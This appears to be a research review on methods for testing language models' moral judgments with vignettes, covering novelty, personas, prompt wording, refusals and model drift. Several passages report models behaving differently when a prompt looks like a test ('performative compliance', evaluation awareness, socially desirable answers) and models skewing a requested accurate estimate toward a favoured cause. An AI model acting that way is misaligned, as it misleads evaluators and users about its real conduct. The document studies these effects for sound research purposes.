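Automatic similarity checks cannot replace these questions. Sauter and Schirmer compared their neutralized base stories with the MoralChoice originals using sentence embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meaning. The average similarity was 0.90, against 0.27 for random pairs. This confirms that the stories kept their subject, but the two versions of Ruta's story would also score as nearly identical. A similarity check could also easily miss an added fact. In one of Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas, killing a gang leader is the only way to save hostages. The variation meant to spell out the benefits of killing him adds that it could prevent "further crimes by the gang", which is a new benefit.

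### Twelve unpublished vignettes

*Discerning What Matters* used its 12 new vignettes in the second of two experiments. In the first, six models and a group of lay people read 12 published vignettes. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, recommended an action and said what other information would help. The researchers picked the best lay answer for each vignette, and 590 assessors compared the answers in pairs.

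The researchers used these comparisons to compute a score β for each model relative to the lay answers. A model with score β beats a lay answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β)). No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks. On the task of identifying relevant features, GPT-4o scored 0.33, so its answers beat lay answers 58% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.14, or 53%.

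For the second experiment, GPT-4o modified 30 narratives from a database of 351, and an expert in moral philosophy chose 12. This time professional philosophers answered as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for identifying relevant features fell to −0.35, a 41% win rate. It did significantly worse than the lay people on this task, as did Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek Chat, but the other three models did not. The philosophers did no better than the lay people on any task.

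Memorization may not explain the drop, because the new stories also lacked the loaded words mentioned earlier and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant details. In one, a volunteer visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a cat. The three children are thin and wear threadbare clothes, but the story also mentions a passing train, barking dogs and the volunteer's sexuality.

The lay people who wrote the comparison answers were also different, and most of the assessors lived in the United Kingdom, whereas most of the earlier assessors had lived in the United States or Canada. Since every score is relative to the best lay answers, a stronger set of lay answers would have lowered every model's score.

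The pattern across tasks slightly favors the clutter explanation. Models fell behind people at finding and weighting the relevant features, which clutter makes harder, but not at giving reasons or reaching conclusions. However, most models had not outperformed people on those last two tasks in the first experiment, so they had little advantage to lose.

Unrelated text can shift a model's answers even on published stories. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short unrelated narratives, such as ones about a foul smell or a pleasant picnic, before MoralChoice scenarios. They tested GPT-4.1 and three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. In the ambiguous scenarios, the probability of choosing a given action moved by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. In the clear-cut scenarios, Llama-3.2-3B was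 30 points less likely to choose the right action after an unpleasant narrative than with no narrative. Compared with neutral narratives, unpleasant ones lowered that probability by at most 9 points in any model, so most of Llama's drop came from adding any narrative at all.

Newer models seem steadier, at least on new stories. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, by largely the same team as *Discerning What Matters*, added clutter to 1,000 vignettes written by GPT-5.4 and asked eight models to list the morally relevant features. The lists often changed in length, but their content stayed similar, with average similarity scores between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated vignettes. A list could still lose one decisive fact without much effect on these averages. The study also compared lists of features, whereas Shaw and colleagues measured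 choices.

Neither study compared published stories with new ones. Separating the effect of novelty from that of clutter takes four sets of stories, published and new, each with and without clutter. For example, a model might identify 80% of the relevant features in plain published stories, 78% in plain new ones, 65% in cluttered published ones and 63% in cluttered new ones. Clutter would then lower its score by 15 points and novelty by 2. A study that used only plain published stories and cluttered new ones would show a drop of 17 points, but not how much of it came from each.

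### Keeping new stories usable

A newly worded story can still have a famous plot, like the airplane version of the trolley problem. Evaluators can ask the model, in a separate call, which well-known dilemma the story resembles, and report the factor effect separately for stories it matches to a known dilemma. They can also include versions in which the stock answer to the famous case makes no sense, such as one where the diversion saves nobody.

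Machine-written stories may also be incoherent. Scherrer and colleagues discarded about two thirds of the ambiguous scenarios that text-davinci-003 wrote. Newer models write better, but automatic filters can miss incoherent stories. The filter in *A Scalable Approach* used a dictionary to score the moral vocabulary of 4,532 generated vignettes and rejected 7.0% of them, but a story can contain many moral words and still make no sense. People need to read both versions of every pair in the test, and the published results should include their ratings of how confusing each version is.

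GPT-4 both wrote stories and judged them in MoralChoice and in Fränken and colleagues' study, as GPT-5.4 did in *A Scalable Approach*. A model in this position may add cues to one version of a pair, perhaps by making the victims more sympathetic whenever the harm is a means, and then respond to those cues when it judges the stories. A familiar style shared by both versions would only shift its judgments of both by the same amount.

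*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) used o4-mini, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet together to write 600 dilemmas "to avoid the bias". Mixing writers reduces the bias without eliminating it, but it also lets researchers measure the bias if they record which model wrote each dilemma. If GPT-5 showed a factor effect of −0.12 on its own dilemmas and −0.06 on Claude's, while Claude showed −0.06 on both, GPT-5's extra −0.06 would probably come from having written the dilemmas itself. The simplest remedy is to use a writer model that is not being tested, preferably one from another developer.

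New stories have no human ratings, which cost money to collect. Fränken and colleagues had people judge 10 of their 50 scenarios, and Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 people on 20 of their 302. A sample like this can be enough to estimate a factor's average effect on human judgments, if the researcher draws the pairs at random. The ratings also need checking. *A Scalable Approach* cites a finding that up to 45% of survey submissions were produced with the help of language models.

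New stories, like edited ones, can no longer be assumed unseen once they are published. Tanmay and colleagues wrote four dilemmas in 2023 to rule out contamination. In 2025, *Discerning What Matters* used two of them as "published" items in its first experiment. That paper also published its own 12 new vignettes in an appendix.

Researchers can slow this process by publishing the template and a few examples while withholding the test items. Since readers cannot inspect the items, an outside reviewer should. Researchers can also publish a cryptographic hash of the file so they can prove later that they did not alter it. For each new generation of models, they can write new items from the template. The new items may be harder or easier than the old ones, so they should test at least one older model on both sets.

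## Deciding whose judgment the model is asked for

Even when a story is new to a model, the model can give its own verdict, advise someone, speak for a character, or estimate what most people would say. Studies often ask for a mix of these responses and then describe every result as the model's moral judgment.

### Four requests about one story

Take Ruta, who reads out an inspection log at her rowing club's dinner and embarrasses Tomas. In one version his embarrassment is what gets the boats checked, and in the other it is a side effect. A researcher could end the prompt in any of these ways:

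| Request | End of the prompt | What could show the answer to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment | "In your judgment, is it permissible for Ruta to read out the log?" | A moral argument, or a conflict with the model's other verdicts |
| Advice | Ruta tells the story herself and asks, "Should I read out the log?" | The same, or bad consequences for Ruta |
| Persona | "Answer as a retired naval officer would. Is it permissible for Ruta to read out the log?" | A survey of retired naval officers |
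| Prediction | "What percentage of American adults would say it is permissible for Ruta to read out the log?" | A survey of American adults |

A thoughtful person's answers could show a different factor effect for each request without contradicting one another. Suppose a philosophy teacher sees no moral difference between the two versions. She still advises Ruta more strongly against the means version, because the members may resent the manipulation. She expects a naval officer to care little about embarrassment, and most people to care somewhat more. Her factor effects might be 0 for her own judgment, −0.20 for her advice, −0.05 for the officer and −0.10 for most people (invented numbers). Their average, about −0.09, is close only to her prediction for most people, and that is a coincidence. A researcher who pooled her answers would conclude that she judges roughly as most people do, although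 the factor has no effect on her own judgment.

The same problem affects comparisons between models. If one study asks GPT for advice and another asks Claude for its own judgment, any difference in factor effects may come from the request rather than the models. The advice prompt also replaces "permissible" with "should", which can change the answer by itself.

Asking a model for advice also differs from testing its conduct. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) tested whether models recommend deception, because recommendations are easier to elicit in a controlled way. The paper acknowledges that these recommendations don't capture what a model would do under stress.

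Predictions have a different limitation. *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* (2023) is a reply by Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues to the finding that GPT-3.5's moral ratings closely track human averages. They argued that a model offers, at best, a snapshot of average opinion over some past period, while moral views keep changing. If a model gives a surprising answer to a new vignette, researchers have to ask people to find out whether they would agree or whether the model has reacted to an odd feature of the prompt.

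### How far a persona moves the answers

A persona is a character or type of person whose answers the model produces. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) gave 15 models 100 persona descriptions and the 30 scored items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Respondents rate, from 0 to 5, how relevant considerations such as harm or loyalty are to right and wrong, and how far they agree with various moral statements. Each model rated every item ten times as each persona, at a temperature of 0.1.

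The study separates two kinds of variation. For each combination of persona and item, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the repeated ratings. They averaged these to get σ̄ and defined moral robustness as

R = 1/σ̄.

Moral susceptibility, S, is the standard deviation of the personas' mean ratings for each item, averaged over the 30 items. A model with a high R gives similar ratings each time it plays the same role, while a high S means that its ratings depend heavily on the role.

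| Model | R | Spread within a role (1/R) | Spread across roles (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.77 |

Model family accounted for 96% of the variation in the logarithm of R. The two Claude models were by far the most robust, followed by Gemini and GPT, then Llama, DeepSeek and Grok. Susceptibility varied much less, with the highest score only 1.6 times the lowest, and showed no clear family pattern. Costa and colleagues infer that robustness comes mainly from the later stages of training, where developers differ most, and susceptibility from the initial training on text, where they differ least. This is plausible, but the comparison covers only six families, which differ in many ways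 besides their later training. R also grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero, so a high R partly reflects how strongly a model favors one rating over its neighbors.

The last two columns matter most for someone running a vignette study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave almost identical ratings each time it played the same role, but changing the role moved its ratings about 80 times as much as repeating the prompt did. Even for Grok 4, the ratio was about 2.6. Getting the same verdict from a repeated prompt is therefore little evidence that the verdict would stay the same under a different role.

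These are ratings of general statements, and a role could raise or lower them all without changing any factor effect. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) measured factor effects directly in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, all since superseded, 10,000 dilemmas in which a self-driving car must spare one of two groups. The models answered without a persona and in 14 roles, set by lines such as "You are a progressive person". For each role, the researchers calculated the AMCEs of nine features, such as the number of people and their age and social status.

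They compared two opposing roles by calculating the Euclidean distance between their AMCEs across the nine features. For GPT-4o, the distance between the conservative and progressive roles was 0.48, the same as if each of the nine effects had moved by 0.16, though the actual movement was uneven. GPT-4o tended to spare people of higher social status without a persona, but people of lower status in the progressive role. No demographic group in the human data reversed any of the nine preferences.

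A persona can change the sign of a factor effect, and it doesn't necessarily make the model answer more like the people it names. GPT-4o's distance from human respondents as a whole was 0.852 without a persona, but its distance from actual progressives was 1.160 in the progressive role. The model seems to have exaggerated a political difference that hardly affects how people answer these dilemmas.

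In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) used 131 relationship dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole on which human raters had split evenly. They asked four models to rate who was to blame, from 1 (the poster) to 5 (the others). The models answered as 500 personas, each combining an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. Ideology and personality had the strongest effects.

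GPT-4o averaged 2.86 without a persona and lower for every persona group, so playing a role made it blame the author more. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B blamed the author less when given a persona. No standard correction can therefore convert results obtained with personas into results without them.

The study also placed the model inside the story, with instructions such as "Imagine that you are the narrator of the following moral dilemma". This comparison used 100 of the personas.

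| Point of view | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Outside observer | 2.72 | 2.71 |
| Narrator | 3.30 | 3.83 |
| Narrator's opponent | 1.82 | 2.28 |

Both models shifted blame to the other side. The gap between narrator and opponent was about 1.5 points on a scale that spans only 4 points. Averaging the two parties' views doesn't reliably recover the observer's view. The midpoint is about 2.6 for GPT-4o, close to its observer score, but about 3.1 for Llama. An advice prompt also comes from one party to the conflict, so it may similarly pull the model toward that party.

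### When nobody assigns a persona

A model given no persona may still answer in a role, because developers train chat models to respond as an assistant with a certain character. *Governing AI through character* examines how Anthropic's public texts prescribe the character of its model Claude, including when it may disagree or refuse. The paper uses "moral compression" to mean turning conflicting moral views into principles, trait labels or scores that a developer can use in training. A factor effect measured without a persona may therefore reflect the assistant character. Liu and colleagues raise the same doubt about earlier studies, whose results could reflect either a model's own tendencies or an implicit persona.

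A no-persona baseline can also be based on very few answers. In the questionnaire study by Costa and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a persona averaged 2.00 on items about harm, while the average for all models was 4.11. The model's standard errors on the five groups of items were exactly 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5. Two usable items per group would produce standard errors like these, so the low average may reflect missing answers more than indifference to harm.

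A model may also give the answer it infers is expected. Psychologists call this socially desirable responding when people do it. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) varied how many personality questions a model saw and found that models could infer from this that they were being evaluated. Their answers then shifted toward the desirable end of the scale, by 1.20 human standard deviations for GPT-4 and 0.98 for Llama 3.

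Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested a remedy on nine models. They gave the models personas with known personality profiles, then had them choose between pairs of statements that were about equally desirable. This format greatly reduced the bias found with ordinary rating scales and still recovered most of each profile. The remedy is harder to apply to moral vignettes because the desirable answer to a moral question is often the one good moral judgment would give, whereas the desirable answer to a personality item may be unrelated to the trait. Matching moral options for desirability could therefore remove part of what the test is meant to measure. The remedy is best suited to dilemmas in which there are respectable reasons for both options.

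### Disguising what the test is about

Researchers can also hide the feature that might show a model it is being tested. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, did this with demographic information in 100 everyday dilemmas. Each dilemma offered two options, one better for a person in the story. The models first chose without knowing the person's gender or ethnicity. They then chose again after reading a label, such as "woman, Hispanic", or after solving a logic puzzle that revealed the same information.

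The study counted how often the added information turned a decision against the person and how often it turned one in their favor. The main analysis covered 13 models, because a fourteenth mostly failed to give usable answers. Changes against the person were 4.4 percentage points more frequent with the hardest puzzles than with labels, while changes in the person's favor were only 0.9 points more frequent. Nearly all the models' readable puzzle answers were correct, so misidentifying the person doesn't explain the difference.

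Shafiei and colleagues use "performative compliance" to describe a model that treats people fairly when the prompt looks like a fairness test and less fairly when it doesn't. They argue that a general disturbance, such as the effort of solving a puzzle, would have raised both rates equally. But a disturbance could combine with a real effect of the hidden label. If the puzzle raised both rates by 2.65 points, and hiding the label added 1.75 to one and subtracted 1.75 from the other, the rates would rise by exactly 4.4 and 0.9 points. The puzzle could then account for more than half of the rise in harmful decisions. The study's control, which kept the puzzle but removed its demographic content, supports this explanation for smaller open models, where the reasoning load explained most of the gap. For frontier models, the visibility of the label mattered more.

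Whether the models became less fair also depends on the standard of fairness. With labels, learning that the person was a woman moved decisions in her favor by a net 2.8 points on average, and with puzzles it moved them against her by 0.9 points. If fairness means that gender should make no difference, the puzzle result is better because it is closer to zero. The same is true of the average net figures for six of the eight groups in the study. However, changes in opposite directions cancel out in these averages, and both kinds of change became more common with the puzzles.

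The study doesn't show that the models recognized a test, since training may have taught them to be careful around demographic labels wherever they appear. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for such recognition in six models, using a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. At each model's best layer, the classifier ranked a random test prompt above a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a model can represent this difference without it affecting a moral verdict.

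There is little direct evidence that recognizing a test changes a model's verdicts on moral vignettes. To get it, researchers need to present the same vignettes with and without signs of a test. *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026) did this with four systems by repeating its moral questions after telling them that an evaluation of moral depth was underway. But if a system had already recognized the unannounced questions as a test, its answers would stay the same, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that recognition has no effect. A stronger comparison would hide the choice in ordinary work, for example by asking the model to draft the agenda for Ruta's dinner and decide whether to include the log.

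### What "own judgment" could mean

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a model has a judgment of its own. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, has argued that a chat model is best understood as playing a role. If so, the verdict it gives when the prompt assigns no persona belongs to the assistant character, and it may make no sense to ask what the model thinks outside any role.

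In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues raise a different concern, the facsimile problem, which is that a model might imitate moral reasoning without responding to the reasons that matter. According to UAB Reporter, May distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The researchers recommend testing models on unfamiliar cases designed to prevent them from succeeding by guessing what people want to hear, such as one involving artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. May doesn't believe current systems are morally competent, but thinks future ones might be.

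A more modest view is that a model's "own judgment" can only mean a pattern of answers that stays stable across prompts. Similarly, *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) attributes a value to a model when its statements or behavior fit a general principle, without assuming that the model follows the principle everywhere.

Their experiments suggest that some of the models' preferences affect more than their answers to direct questions. They asked models to rate leisure activities and, in a separate conversation, to choose at random between two activities for a user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick the activities they had rated higher. In another task, the user wanted an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, but mentioned that an estimate on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause. Most models' estimates shifted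 toward that side. A model that only gave the expected answer to moral questions would have had no obvious reason to do this, because the user had asked for accuracy, though a model playing a kindly assistant might still do it.

Several observations would help to separate these accounts:

- If describing the default assistant explicitly leaves a factor effect unchanged, while other roles move it a long way, the effect probably belongs to that character.
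- A facsimile should fail when the story's surface and its moral reasons come apart. Suppose Tomas has asked Ruta to read out the log because he wants to own up to his mistakes. A model that responds to reasons should object less, while one that has learned to condemn public embarrassment would object as before.
- If the effect shrinks when the choice is hidden in ordinary work, the model was probably giving an expected answer, provided that the disguise hasn't made the story harder to follow.

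An effect that survived all these changes would be strong evidence of a stable disposition, but it wouldn't refute the role-play account, because a model could play one character consistently. The remaining disagreement would be about what to call the disposition and wouldn't affect predictions of the model's verdicts. The facsimile problem matters more in practice, because a model can be stable and still respond to the wrong features.

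### Making the role part of the design

A researcher should choose one of the four requests beforehand and publish the full prompt, including any system prompt (the developer's instructions that precede the user's message). If the study needs two requests, the researcher should analyze the results for each separately. The researcher should also start a new conversation for each vignette, since a long run of similar questions can look like a test.

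Every persona study needs a baseline without a persona and should report the number of usable answers for it. It also needs a control persona irrelevant to the story, such as a person who lives on the third floor. Unrelated text can shift a model's verdicts, so a change under "You are a conservative person" might come partly from adding any sentence to the prompt.

The roles then become another condition in the experiment. The researcher runs both versions of each minimal pair in every role and reports the factor effect for each one, the full range, and how often the sign differs from the baseline. Some of that range will be chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the factor effects in 20 roles have a standard deviation of 0.10, and that each has a standard error of 0.06. The roles' real effects then vary by about

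√(0.10² − 0.06²) = 0.08.

If the baseline effect is −0.10, a spread of 0.08 means that some roles probably remove most of the effect and others nearly double it. The baseline figure would still apply to the default assistant under that prompt, but it would poorly predict the effect in a product that gives the same model another character.

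## Wording the question and handling refusals

A model may answer one wording of a moral question, contradict itself on another and refuse a third. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, researchers asked it in several ways whether to sacrifice one life to save five. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. Some of these contradictions may have come from random sampling rather than from the wording.

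### A claim about reasoning models

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. They asked each model about the trolley problem (Switch, with a lever) and the footbridge dilemma, 1,000 times each. GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever in 41.5% of its replies and never endorsed pushing the person. o1-mini endorsed the lever in 99.2% of its replies and the push in 40.1%. Pfeffer and colleagues saw "clear evidence for a systematic shift in ethical stances" and asked whether logically stronger models become more utilitarian (more inclined to judge acts by their total consequences).

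Pfeffer and colleagues used one prompt per dilemma. The trolley prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" It then told the model to answer "only with Yes or No" and to give the number of people who would die. They acknowledged that they had not varied this wording and called for research that varies it.

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, took up the call. The study first repeated the original prompts, 1,000 times per dilemma, with two models that don't reason before answering (GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) and two that do (o3-mini and o3). OpenAI had retired o1-mini by then, and newer models have since overtaken all four. Himmelreich then ran the original prompts again, along with three variants of each, 100 times per model:

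- The reversed variant asked for "No or Yes", as a test of position bias.
- The described variant told the story that the original prompt only named.
- The neutral variant replaced "Should I pull the lever?" with "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?"

The table shows the percentage of replies that endorsed the sacrifice, first for the trolley and then for the footbridge. It leaves out the reversed variant.

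| Model | Original | Described | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14, 0 | 100, 0 | 99, 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100, 7 | 100, 0 | 100, 92 |
| o3-mini | 100, 2 | 100, 71 | 100, 53 |
| o3 | 86, 5 | 94, 43 | 97, 9 |

The trolley half of the original claim did not hold up. GPT-4o looked much less utilitarian than the reasoning models under the original wording, but matched them once the prompt described the case or asked what was permissible. GPT-4o-mini, which is also not a reasoning model, endorsed pulling the lever in 99% of 1,000 replies to the original prompt. The GPT-4o-mini result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model also answered "Yes" in 91% of its replies to an extra variant in which "Yes" meant leaving the lever alone.

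The footbridge half of the finding held up only in part. When the prompt described the case, o3-mini endorsed pushing in 71% of replies and o3 in 43%, while the other two models never did. But with the neutral prompt, o3 endorsed it in only 9% of replies and GPT-4o-mini in 92%. The results therefore support only a narrow claim, that these reasoning models were more willing to recommend pushing when a user described the situation and asked for advice. Even that difference may not come from reasoning, since the models also differ in their training. Switching reasoning on and off within one model would be a better test. Himmelreich adds that "utilitarian" may be the wrong label for these answers, because people who endorse such sacrifices are sometimes egocentric rather than impartially concerned for everyone.

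The wording also changes how much a model's approval depends on the case. Moving from the trolley to the footbridge lowers GPT-4o's approval by 14 percentage points with the original prompts and by 100 with the described ones. For o3-mini, the drop shrinks from 98 points to 29. With the original prompts alone, GPT-4o would appear to be the model least affected by the change of case, but with the described prompts it would appear tied with GPT-4o-mini as the most affected.

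### Which words mattered

Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's low approval to safety refusals caused by the request for advice. The full results for the trolley problem suggest this is only part of the explanation. They include one more variant, which asked "Should you pull the lever?" The figures are percentages of GPT-4o's replies.

| Wording | Yes | No | Discussion without a choice | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
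| Named, "Should I" (original) | 14 | 17 | 48 | 21 |
| Named, "Should you" | 38 | 59 | 3 | 0 |
| Described, "Should I" | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Named, "Is it morally permissible" | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o withheld its verdict in large numbers only when a prompt both asked for advice and named the dilemma without describing it. It gave a verdict every time on the described prompt, which also asked "Should I pull the lever?", and on the neutral prompt, which named the dilemma without describing it. One reason may be that "the Trolley Problem" names a family of cases, and some of GPT-4o's replies asked which one the user meant. The request for a number of deaths may also have contributed, since Himmelreich's supplement prints the described and neutral prompts without it.

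The "Should you" variant eliminated almost all the non-answers, but it also changed the verdict. GPT-4o rejected pulling the lever in 59% of replies. Rewording a question to get a model to answer can therefore also change the verdict it gives.

The question in the neutral prompt is also slightly different. An act can be permissible without being what someone should do, so GPT-4o-mini's replies were not contradictory when 92% called the push permissible but only 7% recommended it. To find out which feature of the wording matters, a researcher should test both a named and a described case with each form of the question. Himmelreich ran three of those four combinations. The missing one, a described case with "Is it morally permissible", is probably the best default for a vignette study because it makes the facts clear and doesn't present the user as someone about to act.

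### Counting replies without a verdict

Researchers have to decide how to count non-answers, and the choice can change the result more than the moral factor does. In the original condition, GPT-4o gave 14 "Yes" replies, 17 "No" replies and 69 non-answers. Its approval rate is 14% of all replies, or 45% (14 of 31) if the researcher drops the non-answers. It would be 83% if every non-answer had been a "Yes". Dropping non-answers also changes Pfeffer and colleagues' result for o1-mini on the footbridge. The model said "Yes" in 40.1% of replies and "No" in 19.4%, so it endorsed the push in 67% of the replies that gave a verdict.

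Refusals cannot explain all of the difference between the prompts. Even if all 69 non-answers meant "Yes", GPT-4o would still have rejected pulling the lever in 17% of replies to the original prompt, compared with none when the prompt described the case.

A factor effect can be distorted if one version of a story draws more non-answers than the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model withholds a verdict in 10% of replies to the side-effect version and 40% of replies to the means version. Among the replies that contain a verdict, 80% are "permissible" for both versions.

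| Treatment of non-answers | Side effect | Means | Factor effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as not approving | 0.72 | 0.48 | −0.24 |
| Drop | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Allow any missing verdict | 0.72 to 0.82 | 0.48 to 0.88 | −0.34 to +0.16 |

Dropping the non-answers gives the right effect only if the missing verdicts would have split like the others. If most of them would have been negative, dropping them hides an aversion to using a harm as a means. Without an assumption about the missing verdicts, the researcher can't tell even the direction of the effect from these data. The researcher should report the non-answer rate for each version, the effect calculated both ways, and the bounds. It is better still to use a pilot study to find a wording that produces few non-answers.

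The refusal count also depends on how the researcher sorts the replies. Many of GPT-4o's replies began with an apology and then discussed the dilemma at length. Himmelreich followed Pfeffer and colleagues in separating these from flat refusals, which gave a refusal rate of 13.7% in the 1,000-reply session. Counting every apology as a refusal raised the rate to 43.6%. The "Yes" and "No" rates were identical under both rules. Himmelreich's program sorted replies by searching for set phrases, but it missed phrases that o3 wrote with curly apostrophes, so the classification of 134 o3 replies had to be corrected.

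Evaluators should also read a sample of the replies before blaming refusals for a strange result. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, asked whether refusals explained models' low scores at reconstructing philosophers' arguments. They read Claude Opus 4.5's written reasoning and found that the model was attempting the task as asked. It lost points partly because it listed too many claims. On questions that asked for an argument's premises, telling the model how many to give raised its score from 0.51 to 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match.

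### Whether a refusal is a moral response

A refusal can be a moral response. Pfeffer and colleagues point out that a model that discusses a hard trade-off without choosing may be acknowledging real ambiguity. A thoughtful person might discuss the footbridge dilemma in a seminar but decline to tell a stranger whether to push someone. In 28 of its replies about the footbridge, o1-mini treated the prompt as a real crisis and directed the user to mental health resources. That would be sensible if the user were standing on a bridge, but it doesn't answer whether the push would be right.

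Himmelreich rejects this reading for GPT-4o, partly because the model went on to discuss the dilemma after its apology. This is weak evidence, since a model would also do that if it judged that both sides had merit. The described prompt provides better evidence, because it asked the same question about the same deaths and GPT-4o answered "Yes" every time. If the moral difficulty of the choice had caused the non-answers, spelling out the choice should not have removed them. The non-answers therefore don't count as verdicts against pulling the lever, or as evidence that the case was hard for GPT-4o.

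Technical settings can also determine whether a model refuses. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* included two veterinary dilemmas that some models refused to judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused at least 471 of 480 requests to rate them when reasoning was off or set to low, but none of 480 requests to rate the same stories when it had a fixed reasoning budget. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's refusals look more like a response to content. Of its 121 flagged replies, 81 concerned assisted suicide, and 118 discussed the case but declined to put a moral question on a numeric scale. An objection to the format alone should have appeared about equally often across the 20 dilemmas, although the study classifies these replies as a failure to follow the format.

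A researcher can test whether a model declines to choose for moral reasons by varying the moral difficulty and the wording separately. Suppose a model declines in 40% of replies when five people die under either option, and in 2% when the choice is between five deaths and a broken fence. If that difference persists across several wordings, the model is responding to the difficulty of the choice. If the rate instead changes with the wording and stays the same across the two dilemmas, the refusals are an artifact of the wording. The researcher can also offer a third answer, such as "neither course is clearly right", which lets the model express doubt in a form that can be counted.

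### The same prompt on another day

Himmelreich sent the original trolley prompt to GPT-4o on March 5 and again on March 14, 2026, with the same model version and settings. The approval rate was 30% in the first session and 14% in the second. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, because the standard error for the second session's 100 replies is only about 4 points. The rate was also stable within the first session, between 30.0% and 30.4% in each quarter of the 1,000 replies. Pfeffer and colleagues had obtained 41.5% from the same model version, probably in late 2024.

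Most of the change between the two March sessions was a rise in non-answers, from 49% to 69%. Among replies that gave a verdict, approval fell from 59% to 45%, but the second session contained only 31 such replies, so the standard error of that difference is about 9 points. GPT-4o may have answered less often while its verdicts stayed the same. Himmelreich suggests that OpenAI changed its safety filters or another part of the system that serves the model. OpenAI's interface returns a code, the system fingerprint, that identifies this configuration, but Himmelreich had not recorded it.

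In a second case, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026 on 768 matched trials. Anthropic states that it does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, although the surrounding system can change. With reasoning off, one measure of the model's sensitivity to option order fell by about half, while a measure of its yes-no bias stayed the same to three decimal places. The size of the drop is uncertain because it rests on 11 matched groups of prompts. By August, the model had also begun to refuse the two veterinary dilemmas. A researcher who checked only the yes-no measure would have concluded that nothing had changed.

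Models' answers do not always drift over time. When the same study repeated identical prompts to two Claude models two to four weeks apart, the answers matched 97.5% to 98.8% of the time. A GPT model's answers matched only 85.6% of the time after a few days, though this may reflect ordinary variation more than drift.

A study should log enough to let others investigate such a change:

- the date and time of every call
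- the model name requested and the one returned
- the system fingerprint or equivalent, where the provider supplies one
- the complete request, including any system prompt, temperature and reasoning setting
- the amount of reasoning the model actually used
- the raw reply, and the version of the rules used to classify it

The complete request matters because software can add text that the researcher never sees. By default, Anthropic's command-line program sent a moral question along with descriptions of 30 tools and a 17,766-character system prompt about software engineering. Sending requests directly to the provider's API avoids these additions.

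Logging helps explain drift but doesn't remove its effect. If a researcher collects all the side-effect stories in June and all the means stories in August, any change in the model between those months will look like a factor effect. Mixing the two versions throughout the collection period spreads the change evenly over both. Repeating a small fixed set of prompts in every session shows whether a change has occurred. Drift doesn't undermine Himmelreich's comparison of wordings because the original prompt ran again with the variants on March 14, so the contrast between 14% and 100% doesn't depend on data from nine days earlier.

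### Changing the answers on offer

All of Himmelreich's prompts demanded a "Yes" or a "No". In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, an influential early warning about this kind of demand, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined the use of a popular political questionnaire on language models. They found that most earlier studies had forced models to pick one of its printed answers. Models answered differently when the prompt did not force a choice, and differently again when the questions were open-ended. Their answers also depended on how the prompt forced the choice. The models are old and the subject was politics, but the same doubt applies to any moral verdict obtained in only one format.

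A strict format can also hide a model's reluctance to answer. In a test on a questionnaire about motivation, *R.U.Psycho?* found refusals or apologies in 0.07% of replies to an ordinary prompt and in none when the prompt required a structured data format. Both rates are so low that the test is weak evidence about moral dilemmas. But a format that reduces refusals leaves fewer missing answers without showing what the model would have said if it could answer freely. Open answers avoid this problem but take more work, since a person or a second model has to sort them into verdicts.

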